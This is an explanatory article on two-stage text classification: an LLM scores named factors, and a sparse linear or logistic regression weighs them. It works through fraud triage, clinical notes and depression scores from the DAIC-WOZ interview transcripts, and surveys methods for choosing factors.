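# Sparse linear classifiers built on factors that a language model extracts from text

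## What the method does and what it replaces

Text classification means sorting documents into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do this directly when someone pastes in a document and asks which category it belongs to. Alternatively, the same LLM can answer a fixed list of narrow questions about the document, such as "has the writer already sent money?" A small formula then multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can read the weights. When the list of questions is short, the formula is a sparse linear classifier.

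### Two routes from a text to a label

Suppose a consumer agency receives written reports of suspected scams and has to decide which to investigate first. The *label* of a report is what the agency wants to know about it, such as whether investigators eventually confirmed a fraud. The agency has a few thousand old reports with known labels, and new reports keep arriving without labels.

Direct LLM judgment needs none of the old reports. The agency writes a prompt asking whether the report describes a fraud, yes or no, and attaches the text. This is *zero-shot* prompting if the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains a handful. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) explains why this works. An LLM estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or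 a piece of one), so a question with two permitted answers turns it into a classifier that returns the more likely answer, which may not be the true label. The last step inside an LLM has the same form as the small formula, weights times features. But the features are thousands of unnamed internal quantities, and the model has billions of weights, so a person can't tell from them why the model gave its answer.

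The agency could also use its old reports to *fine-tune* a neural language model, which means continuing to train the model's weights on labelled examples. This requires labelled data, and the resulting model is about as opaque as the original.

In the two-stage method, someone first writes down the *factors*, which are named properties of a report such as "money has already been sent". An LLM, called the *extractor*, then reads every old report and gives each factor a value, either yes or no or a point on a scale. This produces a table with one row per report and one column per factor. The agency fits the weights on most of the rows, the *training data*, and measures accuracy on the rest, the *test data*. Fang and colleagues also want the rows reserved for checking an LLM kept out of the examples in its prompt, since an LLM that has already seen the answers will match them more closely than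 it would match new ones.

The method still uses an LLM, and how the LLM concludes that money has been sent is as obscure as how it would have concluded that there was fraud. But the question is now smaller, so a caseworker can check the answer against the report in ten seconds instead of redoing the investigation.

### The formula, with a worked example

The usual formula for a yes/no label is logistic regression:

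$$P(\text{fraud}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Each $x$ is a factor's value, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The intercept, $b_0$, is the score of a report with no factors present, and each other $b$ is the coefficient of the corresponding factor. The score $z$ is in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5.

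A hypothetical classifier for the agency has an intercept of −3.0 and three weighted factors: the caller asked for payment by gift card (+2.0), money has already been sent (+1.2), and the company the caller named has confirmed that the contact is genuine (−0.8).

| Factors present | Score (log-odds) | Odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Money sent | −1.8 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
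| Gift card | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Gift card, money sent | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| All three | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A report with the first two factors scores −3.0 + 2.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, a probability of 0.55. Without "money already sent", the score drops to −1.0, a probability of 0.27. If the agency investigates everything above 0.5, it would not investigate this report without that factor. A caseworker who finds that the extractor misread the report can flip the factor's value and redo the sum on paper.

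When a factor is present, it multiplies the odds of fraud by a fixed amount called the *odds ratio*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the factor's coefficient. Sent money has a weight of +1.2, so it multiplies the odds by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ whatever else the report contains. The ratio is about 7.4 for the gift card and about 0.45 for the company's confirmation. The change in probability depends on which other factors are present. Sent money raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.14 when there are no other factors, and from 0.27 to 0.55 when the caller asked for gift cards.

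Giving each factor the same weight in every case also limits the model. For example, a gift card request may matter much less once the company has vouched for the caller, but the model can't express this unless someone adds a factor for the combination.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

A linear model over text can be sparse because a person or an LLM wrote a short list of factors they judged relevant, and the model uses all of them. It can also start from a long list and lose most of it during fitting, when a penalty on the size of the coefficients (the standard one is the lasso) pushes many of them to exactly zero. The resulting models may look alike, but only in the second case did fitting to the training data determine which factors were kept.

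Published work mixes the two. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), a recent example of the method, uses a short list of ten yes/no factors and an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) starts from between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset and fits the final layer with an elastic net, a blend of the L2 and lasso penalties that is almost entirely lasso in the paper's settings.

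Long lists of factors also require many LLM calls. If the extractor takes one question at a time, it needs a separate call for each factor in each text. Sun and colleagues estimated that this would take about 267 million calls for a dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, and instead scored their concepts with a text-similarity model, which takes less compute.

### Where the idea came from

The general design is older than LLMs. A *concept bottleneck model* must pass its input through named, human-readable concepts before it predicts a label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and credited face and animal recognition systems from 2009 that had worked the same way. Ordinary neural networks later overtook those systems on accuracy.

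One concept bottleneck model graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird in photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the typical error was 0.418 grade points, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the standard network got 17.5% of photographs wrong, while the bottleneck versions got between 19.9% and 24.3% wrong. The best of these was trained in a way that let the concepts shift slightly to suit the final task. Only the bird model had a linear last step, as the x-ray model used a small neural network to turn its concepts into a grade.

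Koh and colleagues cared most about intervention. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a smudge, she can correct that one value and the grade updates. When they simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the standard network. They cautioned that editing a concept shows only how the model responds, not that changing the thing itself would change the outcome. Likewise, in the fraud example, deleting "money already sent" lowers the score but doesn't make the caller any more honest.

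*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A neuron labelled "wing colour" might be responding to something else. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a further problem with the classical design. It needs a list of concepts fixed in advance and training examples annotated with every one of them, and both are hard to get for text.

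LLMs removed the need for annotation. In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), clinical experts wrote a short list of factors as plain questions. Flan-T5-XXL then answered them zero-shot. This open model is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so patient records could stay on site. A logistic regression combined the answers, using an L2 penalty rather than a lasso.

The experiments covered four tasks on public hospital data. Three used clinical notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death during the stay, and a set of diagnostic categories. The factors for these tasks were the ten most common diagnosis codes, each turned into a question, plus two custom questions about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. The fourth task was to assign 12 labels to chest x-ray reports, using 105 questions from a radiologist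 on the team. Each of the extractor's answers went into the linear classifier either as a yes/no value or as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Margins of error are mostly between 0.02 and 0.03.

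| Model | Diagnostic categories | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct LLM judgment | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Linear model, yes/no factors | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Linear model, graded factors | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Linear model, recorded diagnosis codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Linear model, 30,000 word counts | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
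| Fine-tuned classifier (ClinicalBERT) | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

With graded factors, the two-stage method beat direct judgment by the same LLM on two tasks and roughly tied with it on the other two. With yes/no answers, it did worse on all four tasks and fell behind direct judgment on two. Both versions did worse than the fine-tuned classifier and plain word counts. The x-ray results somewhat overstate how well the classifier and word counts perform, because a program generated the labels from the same reports, which often state the label explicitly.

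The linear model's advantage over direct judgment on the x-ray reports is also narrower than it looks. Direct judgment did better on four of the 12 labels, and much of the average gap comes from one label, "No Finding", on which the LLM's direct answers ranked the reports nearly backwards (0.230, against 0.906 for the linear model). Without that label, the average advantage falls from about 0.10 to about 0.05. Flan-T5-XXL is also a weak model by 2026 standards, so these results don't show how a current LLM would compare.

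Surprisingly, the extractor's guesses at the diagnosis codes, together with the two custom questions, predicted death better than the recorded codes did. The custom questions account for part of the difference, but without them the graded answers still scored 0.752, against 0.697 for the recorded codes. The extractor's confidence may have carried information about how ill the patient was, beyond the diagnosis named in the question. That would improve accuracy but make the factor's name a less reliable description of what it measures.

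The readable weights were useful. The radiologist had marked beforehand which factors ought to matter for which label, and for ten of the 12 labels the fitted coefficients ranked those factors higher than chance would. One coefficient had the wrong sign. The model counted a dark area at the top of the lung as evidence *against* collapse, although such an area suggests air around the lung, which can cause part of it to collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find something as urgent as air around the lung often don't report the less serious collapse. In another case, the radiologist went through the factors behind an apparent false alarm for fluid in the lungs and concluded that the model was right and the label was wrong.

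The researchers acknowledged that asking "is the patient at risk of death?" in order to predict death explains nothing, because the factor itself then needs explaining. There was in general no easy way to verify that the extractor was answering the question it had been given. They called the system far from ready to deploy.

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) also replaced the expert in the first step, choosing the factors. In its Text Bottleneck Models, an LLM proposes at most 30 factors per dataset and then measures them. Across 12 datasets, the models were competitive with few-shot GPT-4 but fell short of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The datasets were small, with about 250 examples each according to *ClinStructor* (2025). That paper describes a later system for clinical notes that extracts all its factors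 in one pass to save money.

### What makes a classification high-stakes

A classification is high-stakes when a mistake causes someone a serious loss that is hard to recover, and often that person is also owed a reason for the decision. Consumer credit is a standard example. Butler and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to explain why they turned an applicant down. Saying that a model made the decision does not explain it.

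People on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, send their case managers around two million online messages a month, and some of those messages suggest that the writer is at risk of harm. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a logistic regression to flag the urgent ones, according to its *Urgent Journal Messages*, a record from October 2025. The model's inputs are words and phrases that a pattern search finds in the message, with no LLM involved. In 2024, about 15% of flagged messages were urgent, and the model caught about 80% of the urgent ones. The true share caught may be lower, because the staff who supplied the training labels had only flagged messages containing certain key words. Case managers still review every message, so they read the urgent ones that the model misses, but later.

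The same department uses a language model to classify its paper letters directly, about 25,000 documents a day. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes how the model, BART, matches each letter zero-shot against themes such as suicide or domestic abuse, with no hand-set weights. Staff review the letters it flags. The department gives no accuracy figures for the system.

In the third case, which went to court, two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, were looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in spring 2025. The process ended more than 1,400 grants. According to the Southern District of New York (2026), one of the employees pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and requested a yes or no with a brief reason.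 He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered that a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses was related to DEI because it would shed light on Jewish thought.

Writing down a list of factors would have forced someone to say what counted, but it would not have ensured that the factors were good. The same employee had already searched the grants for key words, which were kept in a spreadsheet tab called "Detection Codes" and included "Citizenship", "Equality" and "Melting Pot". Anyone could read these criteria, but the court observed that many of the subjects they matched were ones Congress had named as appropriate for the agency to support.

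## A complete example with interview transcripts and depression scores

*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) tests the two-stage method on recorded interviews, using factors from the clinical literature. The aim was to predict how depressed speakers had reported feeling on a questionnaire from transcripts of their conversations. The paper is a good example to follow from start to finish because it includes the exact prompt, every question and a comparison with direct LLM judgment.

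### The interviews and the questionnaire

The transcripts come from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, which the University of Southern California recorded with members of the public and US veterans in Los Angeles. Each participant sat alone in a room and talked for 5 to 20 minutes with "Ellie", an animated interviewer on a screen. In the original corpus, DAIC-WOZ (for "Wizard of Oz"), a person in another room controlled Ellie and chose from 191 fixed prompts. The extended corpus, E-DAIC, adds interviews in which software ran Ellie on its own.

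Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 24. A total of 10 or more is the usual cutoff for recommending a proper assessment. The score is self-reported and is not a diagnosis. About 30% of the DAIC-WOZ participants scored 10 or more.

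Lee and colleagues fitted their model on 140 DAIC-WOZ interviews and tested it on another 46, following the corpus's standard split. They also tested it on 86 interviews from E-DAIC. The automatic transcripts supplied with E-DAIC contained many errors, so the team transcribed the recordings again with newer software and corrected the results by hand. A clinic using automatic screening would have to correct its transcripts too or accept more errors in them.

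### From transcript to predicted score

The extractor was Llama 3.1 70B, an open LLM from 2024. Each prompt contained a whole interview and one question, and asked for only a number from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely"). Asking 23 questions about each of the 272 interviews took more than 6,000 prompts.

Eight of the questions restate the items of the PHQ-8, for example "How much does Participant express feeling tired or having little energy?" Five are about language: how positive the speaker's tone is, how negative it is, how much they talk about themselves, how much they talk about the present, and how finely they distinguish similar emotions. The other ten cover cognitive distortions, habits of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy is meant to change. One of these is "To what extent does Participant ignore the positive things that happen to them?"

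The outcome is a number, so the model is an ordinary linear regression, and the weighted sum is the predicted PHQ-8 score rather than log-odds. Before fitting, the researchers rescaled every factor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If poor sleep had a coefficient of 1.5, someone one standard deviation above average on that factor would have a predicted score 1.5 points higher than someone at the average, other factors being equal.

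The fit had no sparsity penalty, so all 23 factors stayed in the model, with about six training interviews per factor. The model is sparse only in the sense that the researchers wrote a short list of factors.

### How far off the predictions were

The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the predicted and the reported score.

| Model | DAIC-WOZ test (46 people) | E-DAIC test (86 people) |
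|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on 23 factors | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| Same, with the prompt reworded | 3.22 | 3.31 |
| Same, with a medically tuned LLM | 2.59 | 3.29 |
| Nonlinear model (support vector regression) | 3.44 | 3.30 |
| Combination of three models, one per group of factors | 3.02 | 3.23 |
| One direct question about severity | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| Ten unrelated questions | 5.12 | 5.45 |

An average error of 2.9 points is large compared with a threshold of 10, since a person who reported 10 could easily get a prediction of 7 or 13. The paper reports its errors in points but not how many people the model put on the correct side of the threshold.

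The direct question was "How severe are Participant's depressive symptoms?" Lee and colleagues fitted a regression to turn those answers into PHQ-8 points as well. This made the comparison fair, because an LLM may rank people sensibly but rate everyone too high, and a regression corrects for that. The factor model still did better by 0.60 points on one test set and 1.01 on the other. The unrelated questions, on topics such as politics, music and food, did much worse, so the factor model's accuracy depends on which questions are asked about a transcript.

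The test sets are small. Assuming normally distributed errors, I roughly estimate that the factor model's figures have 95% margins of about 0.6 points for the 46 people and 0.5 for the 86. The comparison between the two methods is more precise than those margins imply because both scored the same people, and the factor model did better on both test sets. I am more confident that it is better than I am about the size of the difference.

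The tests with changed prompts support the same conclusion. When an LLM reworded the instructions, the factor model's error rose by 0.31 and 0.45 points, about half its lead over the original direct question. In ten runs with some randomness in the extractor's answers, the error ranged from 2.85 to 3.45 on DAIC-WOZ and from 2.98 to 3.59 on E-DAIC. The researchers call the method robust because every run beat the earlier text-based models they compared it with. On DAIC-WOZ, the best of those models had an error of 3.46, so the worst run beat it by only 0.01.

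The medically tuned LLM was better on the first test set and worse on the second. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that a general-purpose LLM performs better under new interview conditions, although the difference on the first set could easily be due to chance. Neither of the more complicated ways of combining the factors beat plain linear regression. This doesn't establish that the underlying relationship is linear, because 140 training interviews give a flexible model little to learn from.

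### A harder comparison

Even without a fitted model, an LLM can do better than it does when asked a single vague question about severity. Merzougui, Dias and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, had five LLMs fill in the eight PHQ-8 items from the DAIC-WOZ transcripts and added up the answers. This is in effect a linear model with every weight fixed at 1, so it needs no training data to set the weights. Errors on the test set ranged from 3.17 to 4.02 with plain zero-shot prompts, and from 2.89 to 3.79 when the LLMs were prompted to reason step by step first.

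The error of 2.89 came from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from the same family as Lee and colleagues' extractor, and it is slightly lower than their 2.91. It is the best of ten results on a small test set, and the same LLM's error was 4.02 without the reasoning, so the result is probably partly luck. Still, it makes it unclear how much the fitted weights and the other 15 factors contributed. When Lee and colleagues used only their eight symptom factors, the error on DAIC-WOZ was 2.97, just 0.06 points worse than with all 23. On the 56 E-DAIC interviews that earlier studies had used for testing, it was 3.14 with the eight factors and 3.07 with all 23.

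A better direct question might also close some of the gap. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) ran 11 open LLMs on the same corpora, prompting them either to rate the eight symptoms one at a time or to give the PHQ-8 total from 0 to 24. When the LLMs answered with numbers, both approaches ranked people equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.78. Lin's LLMs were all smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and none of these experiments shows whether a current LLM would improve more as an extractor or as a direct judge.

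Claims to the best score on these corpora deserve little weight. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, compared 96 model configurations on E-DAIC's official test set of 56 people. The configuration that did best in cross-validation on the other participants ranked 20th on the test set, and the configuration that ranked first on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation. When they resampled the 56 test participants with replacement, the top test-set configuration stayed first only 32% of the time.

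### Did the factors measure what their names say?

Lee and colleagues checked 12 of the 23 factors against measures that did not come from the LLM. Seven of the eight symptom factors correlated with the participant's own answer to the matching PHQ-8 item. The exception was moving or speaking unusually slowly or restlessly, which is hard to detect in a transcript. Three of the four language factors they could check correlated with counts from LIWC, a standard word-counting program.

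The fourth factor was self-focused language, which the extractor scored 8 in 137 of the 140 training interviews. Rescaling a nearly constant factor like this is risky. If the three exceptions were each off by one point, a new interview scored 7 would be almost seven standard deviations from the mean, and even a small coefficient would then change the prediction noticeably.

The researchers had no reference to compare with for the ten cognitive distortions and the ability to distinguish emotions, and no clinician rated the transcripts. Nearly half of the factors therefore depend on the wording of the question alone.

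Even the successful checks are inconclusive, because symptoms of depression tend to occur together. If the extractor formed one overall impression and repeated it for every question, its answers would also correlate with every item. The published check compared each factor only with its own item. A stricter check would test whether the sleep factor tracks reported sleep better than reported mood. Lin found that LLM ratings of the eight symptoms were usually very consistent with one another. Across configurations, this consistency had almost no relation to how well the ratings separated people above and below the PHQ-8 threshold.

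### Which factors mattered most

Lee and colleagues ranked the factors by *structure coefficient*, which is a factor's correlation with the model's predictions. Depressed mood came first at 0.89, followed by negative tone (0.83), sleep problems (0.82), positive tone (−0.82) and "mental filter", the habit of dwelling on negative details (0.82). Only appetite, self-focused language and distinguishing emotions had no significant relation to the predictions.

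They preferred structure coefficients to the regression's own coefficients because many of the factors overlap. Someone who sounds hopeless will usually have a negative tone as well, and small changes in the training data can shift how the regression divides the weight between the two. Structure coefficients avoid that problem, but they don't show whether a factor adds anything to the others, so the five leading factors could all be measuring much the same thing. Recomputing a particular person's score still requires the regression coefficients.

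The researchers kept the three weak factors because dropping them based on test results would have biased the test. A lasso fitted to the training interviews could have removed factors without using the test data.

Learning that depressed mood predicts a high depression score is also not very informative. Eight of the factors paraphrase the questionnaire that supplies the outcome, which is a milder form of the problem McInerney and colleagues saw in asking about risk of death in order to predict death. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) adds the practical objection that assessment interviews usually come with a questionnaire score already, so an estimate from the transcript largely duplicates it. The language factors alone had an error of 3.40 on DAIC-WOZ and the distortions alone 3.60, so the other questions do have some predictive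 value. Models using only those factors are less accurate but reveal more about how depressed people talk.

### What the interviewer gives away

The best-known weakness of DAIC-WOZ is that Ellie's prompts can reveal whether a participant scores as depressed. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained classifiers to separate participants above and below the PHQ-8 threshold, using either the participant's words or only Ellie's prompts. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On 35 held-out interviews, the better type of classifier reached 0.85 from the participants' words and 0.88 from Ellie's prompts alone.

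The classifiers had learned a shortcut from Ellie's questions. When a participant said yes to a question about a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie asked follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". The classifiers could identify many of the depressed participants just from the presence of these follow-up questions, whatever the participants answered. A second type of classifier scored 0.84 using Ellie's prompts from the second half of the interview, where these questions occur, and 0.60 using those from the first half.

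A follow-up, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), found the same kind of bias in E-DAIC and in an Italian corpus. The effect on the official DAIC-WOZ test set was less clear. One type of classifier still did slightly better with Ellie's prompts (0.62 against 0.59), while the other did much worse with them (0.53 against 0.68).

This criticism applies only partly to the factor model. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used contains the whole interview, including Ellie's turns, so a question about therapy could raise the score for depressed mood. But nobody trained the extractor on this corpus, and the regression receives only 23 numbers, so it can't learn to detect a particular prompt from Ellie. Ishikawa and Duke defend their own use of an untrained LLM on these grounds. The best measurement comes from Lin, who gave untrained LLMs only the interviewer's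 speech and got a median AUROC of 0.59, a little above chance. So the leak exists, but it looks small for untrained LLMs of that size. Running the 23 questions again without Ellie's turns would show how much the leak helped this model.

Ellie asks about sleep, mood and past treatment, so the transcripts contain the material the factors need. Ishikawa and Duke trained text classifiers on E-DAIC and applied them to different passages from the same person. The predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average in passages dense with symptoms than in passages that barely mentioned them. E-DAIC is an easy test of whether a model works elsewhere, because it shares DAIC-WOZ's laboratory and interview format. Lee and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that their model works on everyday conversation, social media posts or remote medical appointments, where people may not have been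 asked about sleep.

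## Choosing the factors

A linear model can only weigh the factors in its table. If nobody asks whether the caller wanted gift cards, the fitted weights can't make up for the omission. Lee and colleagues took their 23 questions from a questionnaire and the clinical literature. Many tasks have no such literature, but a list can also come from an LLM or from the texts themselves. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) call finding the best set of concepts for a dataset an open challenge. Their own system, which classifies images, doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. A model describes each picture in ordinary prose, a classifier learns from the descriptions, and the researchers then look for concepts in the trained classifier.

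### Lists written without the data

The main advantage of an expert list is that someone can defend every item before seeing any results. If the list comes from an existing instrument, such as a questionnaire or a triage form, there may also be past human answers to check the extractor against. The experts also choose the list without looking at the labels, so it can't be overfitted to them.

Experts who choose the factors may leave out useful ones. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* that the number of possible factors is effectively infinite. Even "smoking status" could become "has the patient quit smoking?" or the broader "does the patient use any addictive substance?", and an expert who picks one wording can't know whether another would predict better. In one of their experiments, models built on 312 attributes that people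 had chosen and labelled identified 65.8% of bird photographs correctly. Models whose factors came from an automatic search got 68.0%, although the LLM doing the search wasn't told that the task was to identify birds. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the search at least matched the human list.

An LLM can also write the list of factors from a description of the task. For image classification, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, asked GPT-3 for factual sentences about each category and used them as candidate factors. This needs no labels and almost no work, but the lists tend to be generic. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, found this when they asked GPT-5.4 how to assess the persuasiveness of replies in online debates without showing it any examples.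 It named 16 factors, including logical coherence, evidence strength and respectful tone, which are sensible but overlap. When an LLM scored 1,600 real exchanges on them, the scores varied in only about four independent ways, compared with six to eight for 16 factors drawn from the debates.

### Text Bottleneck Models: proposals from errors

The Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues add one factor at a time, each aimed at the current model's mistakes. GPT-4 does all the proposing and measuring. One round goes like this:

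1. Fit a linear or logistic regression on the factors accepted so far.
2. Find texts that look alike to the model but have different labels. The program groups each training text with the ten texts closest to it in factor values, then picks the 20 texts whose groups have the highest error.
3. Show these texts and their labels to GPT-4, along with the accepted and rejected factors, and ask for a new factor that separates the labels.
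4. Have GPT-4 check the wording for common faults and repair it.
5. Have GPT-4 measure the new factor, refit the model, and keep the factor if the score on 100 random training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

Suppose the model already has factors for food quality and atmosphere. Two restaurant reviewers praise both, but one gives three stars and the other five. The three-star reviewer complains that the menu was limited, so a factor for menu variety would distinguish the two reviews.

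Each factor has a definition, a question, a list of permitted answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a number for each answer. Typically, +1 means positive, −1 means negative, and 0 means either "uncertain" or "not mentioned". The search stops after 30 rounds.

Three of the researchers reviewed the factors for six datasets. They judged 25% redundant, 15% to be revealing the label, 9% too hard to answer, 6% subjective and only 1% irrelevant. GPT-4 often repeated itself. For example, in a prompt for detecting fake news, it proposed "misleading information in the title" when the accepted factors already included "misleading information" and "misleading language", and the rejected ones included "misleading headlines".

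Feng and colleagues criticise this kind of search because the LLM sees only a few errors at a time and can't revise a factor once it has been added. Other methods change parts of the loop. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) also add factors step by step, but label them with a small language model to avoid the cost of a large one. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, have too few labelled examples to fit weights, so they predict from the similarity between a text and each concept. Butler and colleagues evolve whole lists of factors.

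### Bayesian concept bottleneck models: swapping factors in and out

Feng and colleagues fix the number of factors in advance, often at around five, and then repeatedly replace the factors themselves. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* describes how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing the data, and a *posterior* describes how plausible it is afterwards. Here each hypothesis is a set of factors. Nobody can write down a prior over infinitely many sets, so they use an LLM's guesses about what might matter instead.

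1. At the start, the LLM extracts short keyphrases from every text, such as "chronic kidney disease". A regression shows which phrases predict the label, and the LLM turns the best ones into a first set of questions.
2. The program removes one factor and splits the training texts at random into two parts.
3. On the first part, it fits a regression using the remaining factors and the keyphrases. The phrases with the largest weights indicate what the remaining factors miss.
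4. The LLM reads those phrases and proposes several replacements. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" it might propose "does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
5. The LLM answers the proposed questions for every text.
6. The program compares how well the old and new sets predict the labels in the second part, and uses the result to decide whether to swap.

For a single candidate, the probability of a swap is

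$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{labels in part 2} \mid \text{labels in part 1, new set})}{P(\text{labels in part 2} \mid \text{labels in part 1, old set})}\right)$$

A candidate that predicts better is always accepted. One that makes the labels half as probable is accepted half the time, which helps the search escape from a set that is only decent. With several candidates, the formula is longer but works the same way.

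The LLM sees only some of the labels because with none it would propose many useless factors, and with all of them there would be no fresh data to catch its mistakes. Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the process settles on the sets of factors that predict best, even if the LLM's guesses are poor. The proof applies to long runs, but their experiments went through the set of factors only five times.

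The output is a collection of models. If 76% of them contain "history of drug use", that percentage is a rough measure of confidence in the factor. The final prediction averages over all of the models, so a caseworker can't reproduce it from one short list of weights. An agency that wants a single calculation that can be done on paper has to use one model instead of the average.

To test whether the search finds the right factors, the researchers took real hospital notes and simulated an outcome from five facts about each patient: drinking, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, the search produced models that predicted as well as one given the true factors. It also recovered more of the true factors than a search based on errors. It kept several versions of the smoking question because the data gave no basis for choosing between them. The test was favourable, since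 the simulated outcome came from a logistic regression on yes/no factors, the same kind of model that the search fits.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Arnaudo and colleagues look for differences between texts and use the labels only later, to fit the classifier. An LLM reads two texts and, without a preset list, lists the properties on which they differ and which text has more of each. After thousands of comparisons, a second LLM groups phrases with the same meaning into factors. A statistical model then converts the comparisons into a score for every text on every factor.

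This model has to allow for two habits of LLMs. They may favour whichever text comes first in the prompt, and they mention some properties more readily than others. For one factor, let $d$ be the first text's true score minus the second's. The model uses two probabilities:

$$P(\text{LLM mentions the factor}) = \sigma\big(\log(e^{d}+e^{-d}) + \gamma\big)$$

$$P(\text{first text wins, if mentioned}) = \sigma(d + \beta)$$

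Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns log-odds into a probability in logistic regression. The term $\log(e^{d}+e^{-d})$ grows with the size of the gap, whichever text scores higher. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how readily the LLM mentions the factor, and $\beta$ measures its preference for the text that comes first. The fitting procedure estimates both along with the scores.

In an experiment with job applications, $\gamma$ for education level was −2.75. Education would therefore be mentioned about 11% of the time when two applicants were equally educated, and 56% of the time when the gap between them was 3. If education isn't mentioned, that also suggests the gap is small. $\beta$ was almost exactly zero in that experiment. But when four LLMs picked the better of two student essays, the corresponding coefficient reached 2.6 in absolute value for some of them. With a coefficient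 that large, an LLM comparing two equally good essays would choose the one in its favoured position 93% of the time.

Finally, the procedure drops factors whose scores are unreliable. The LLM mentioned "narrative framing and tone" in 16% of the job application comparisons, but so inconsistently that the filter removed it. The filter kept "employer prestige", which came up in only 7%, because the mentions matched real differences between the letters.

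The applications were 200 synthetic cover letters for a real Google job. The researchers had planted factors in them, such as years of experience, Python skills and open-source work. After 4,000 comparisons, the pairwise method had 21 reliable factors, and their scores tracked all 16 of the planted factors that it was supposed to find. When GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters in one prompt and wrote a list of 21 factors, they tracked 13 of the 16. Scoring the letters 20 times with that list, to match the cost of the pairwise method, did not recover the other three. However, the single prompt cost $0.26, compared with $3.45 for the pairwise method.

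The perfect result was somewhat lucky. When the researchers resampled the comparisons and repeated the grouping, the procedure tracked 14 or 15 of the 16 factors. Its lead over the single prompt averaged about two factors in reruns on resampled letters. The letters were also unusually easy to analyse because the planted factors were almost uncorrelated, whereas education, experience and employer prestige tend to be correlated in real applications.

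The second experiment used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The task was to tell which of two replies to the same post had changed the poster's mind. From 6,000 comparisons among 300 exchanges, the procedure found 29 factors that describe replies, 16 of them reliable. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to 400 pairs of replies and tested it on 800 other pairs.

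| Basis for the prediction | Number of inputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built word and style features | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| All factors from pairwise comparison | 29 | 62.6% |
| Reliable factors only | 16 | 62.1% |
| Text embedding (unnamed numbers from a neural network) | 3,072 | 61.6% |
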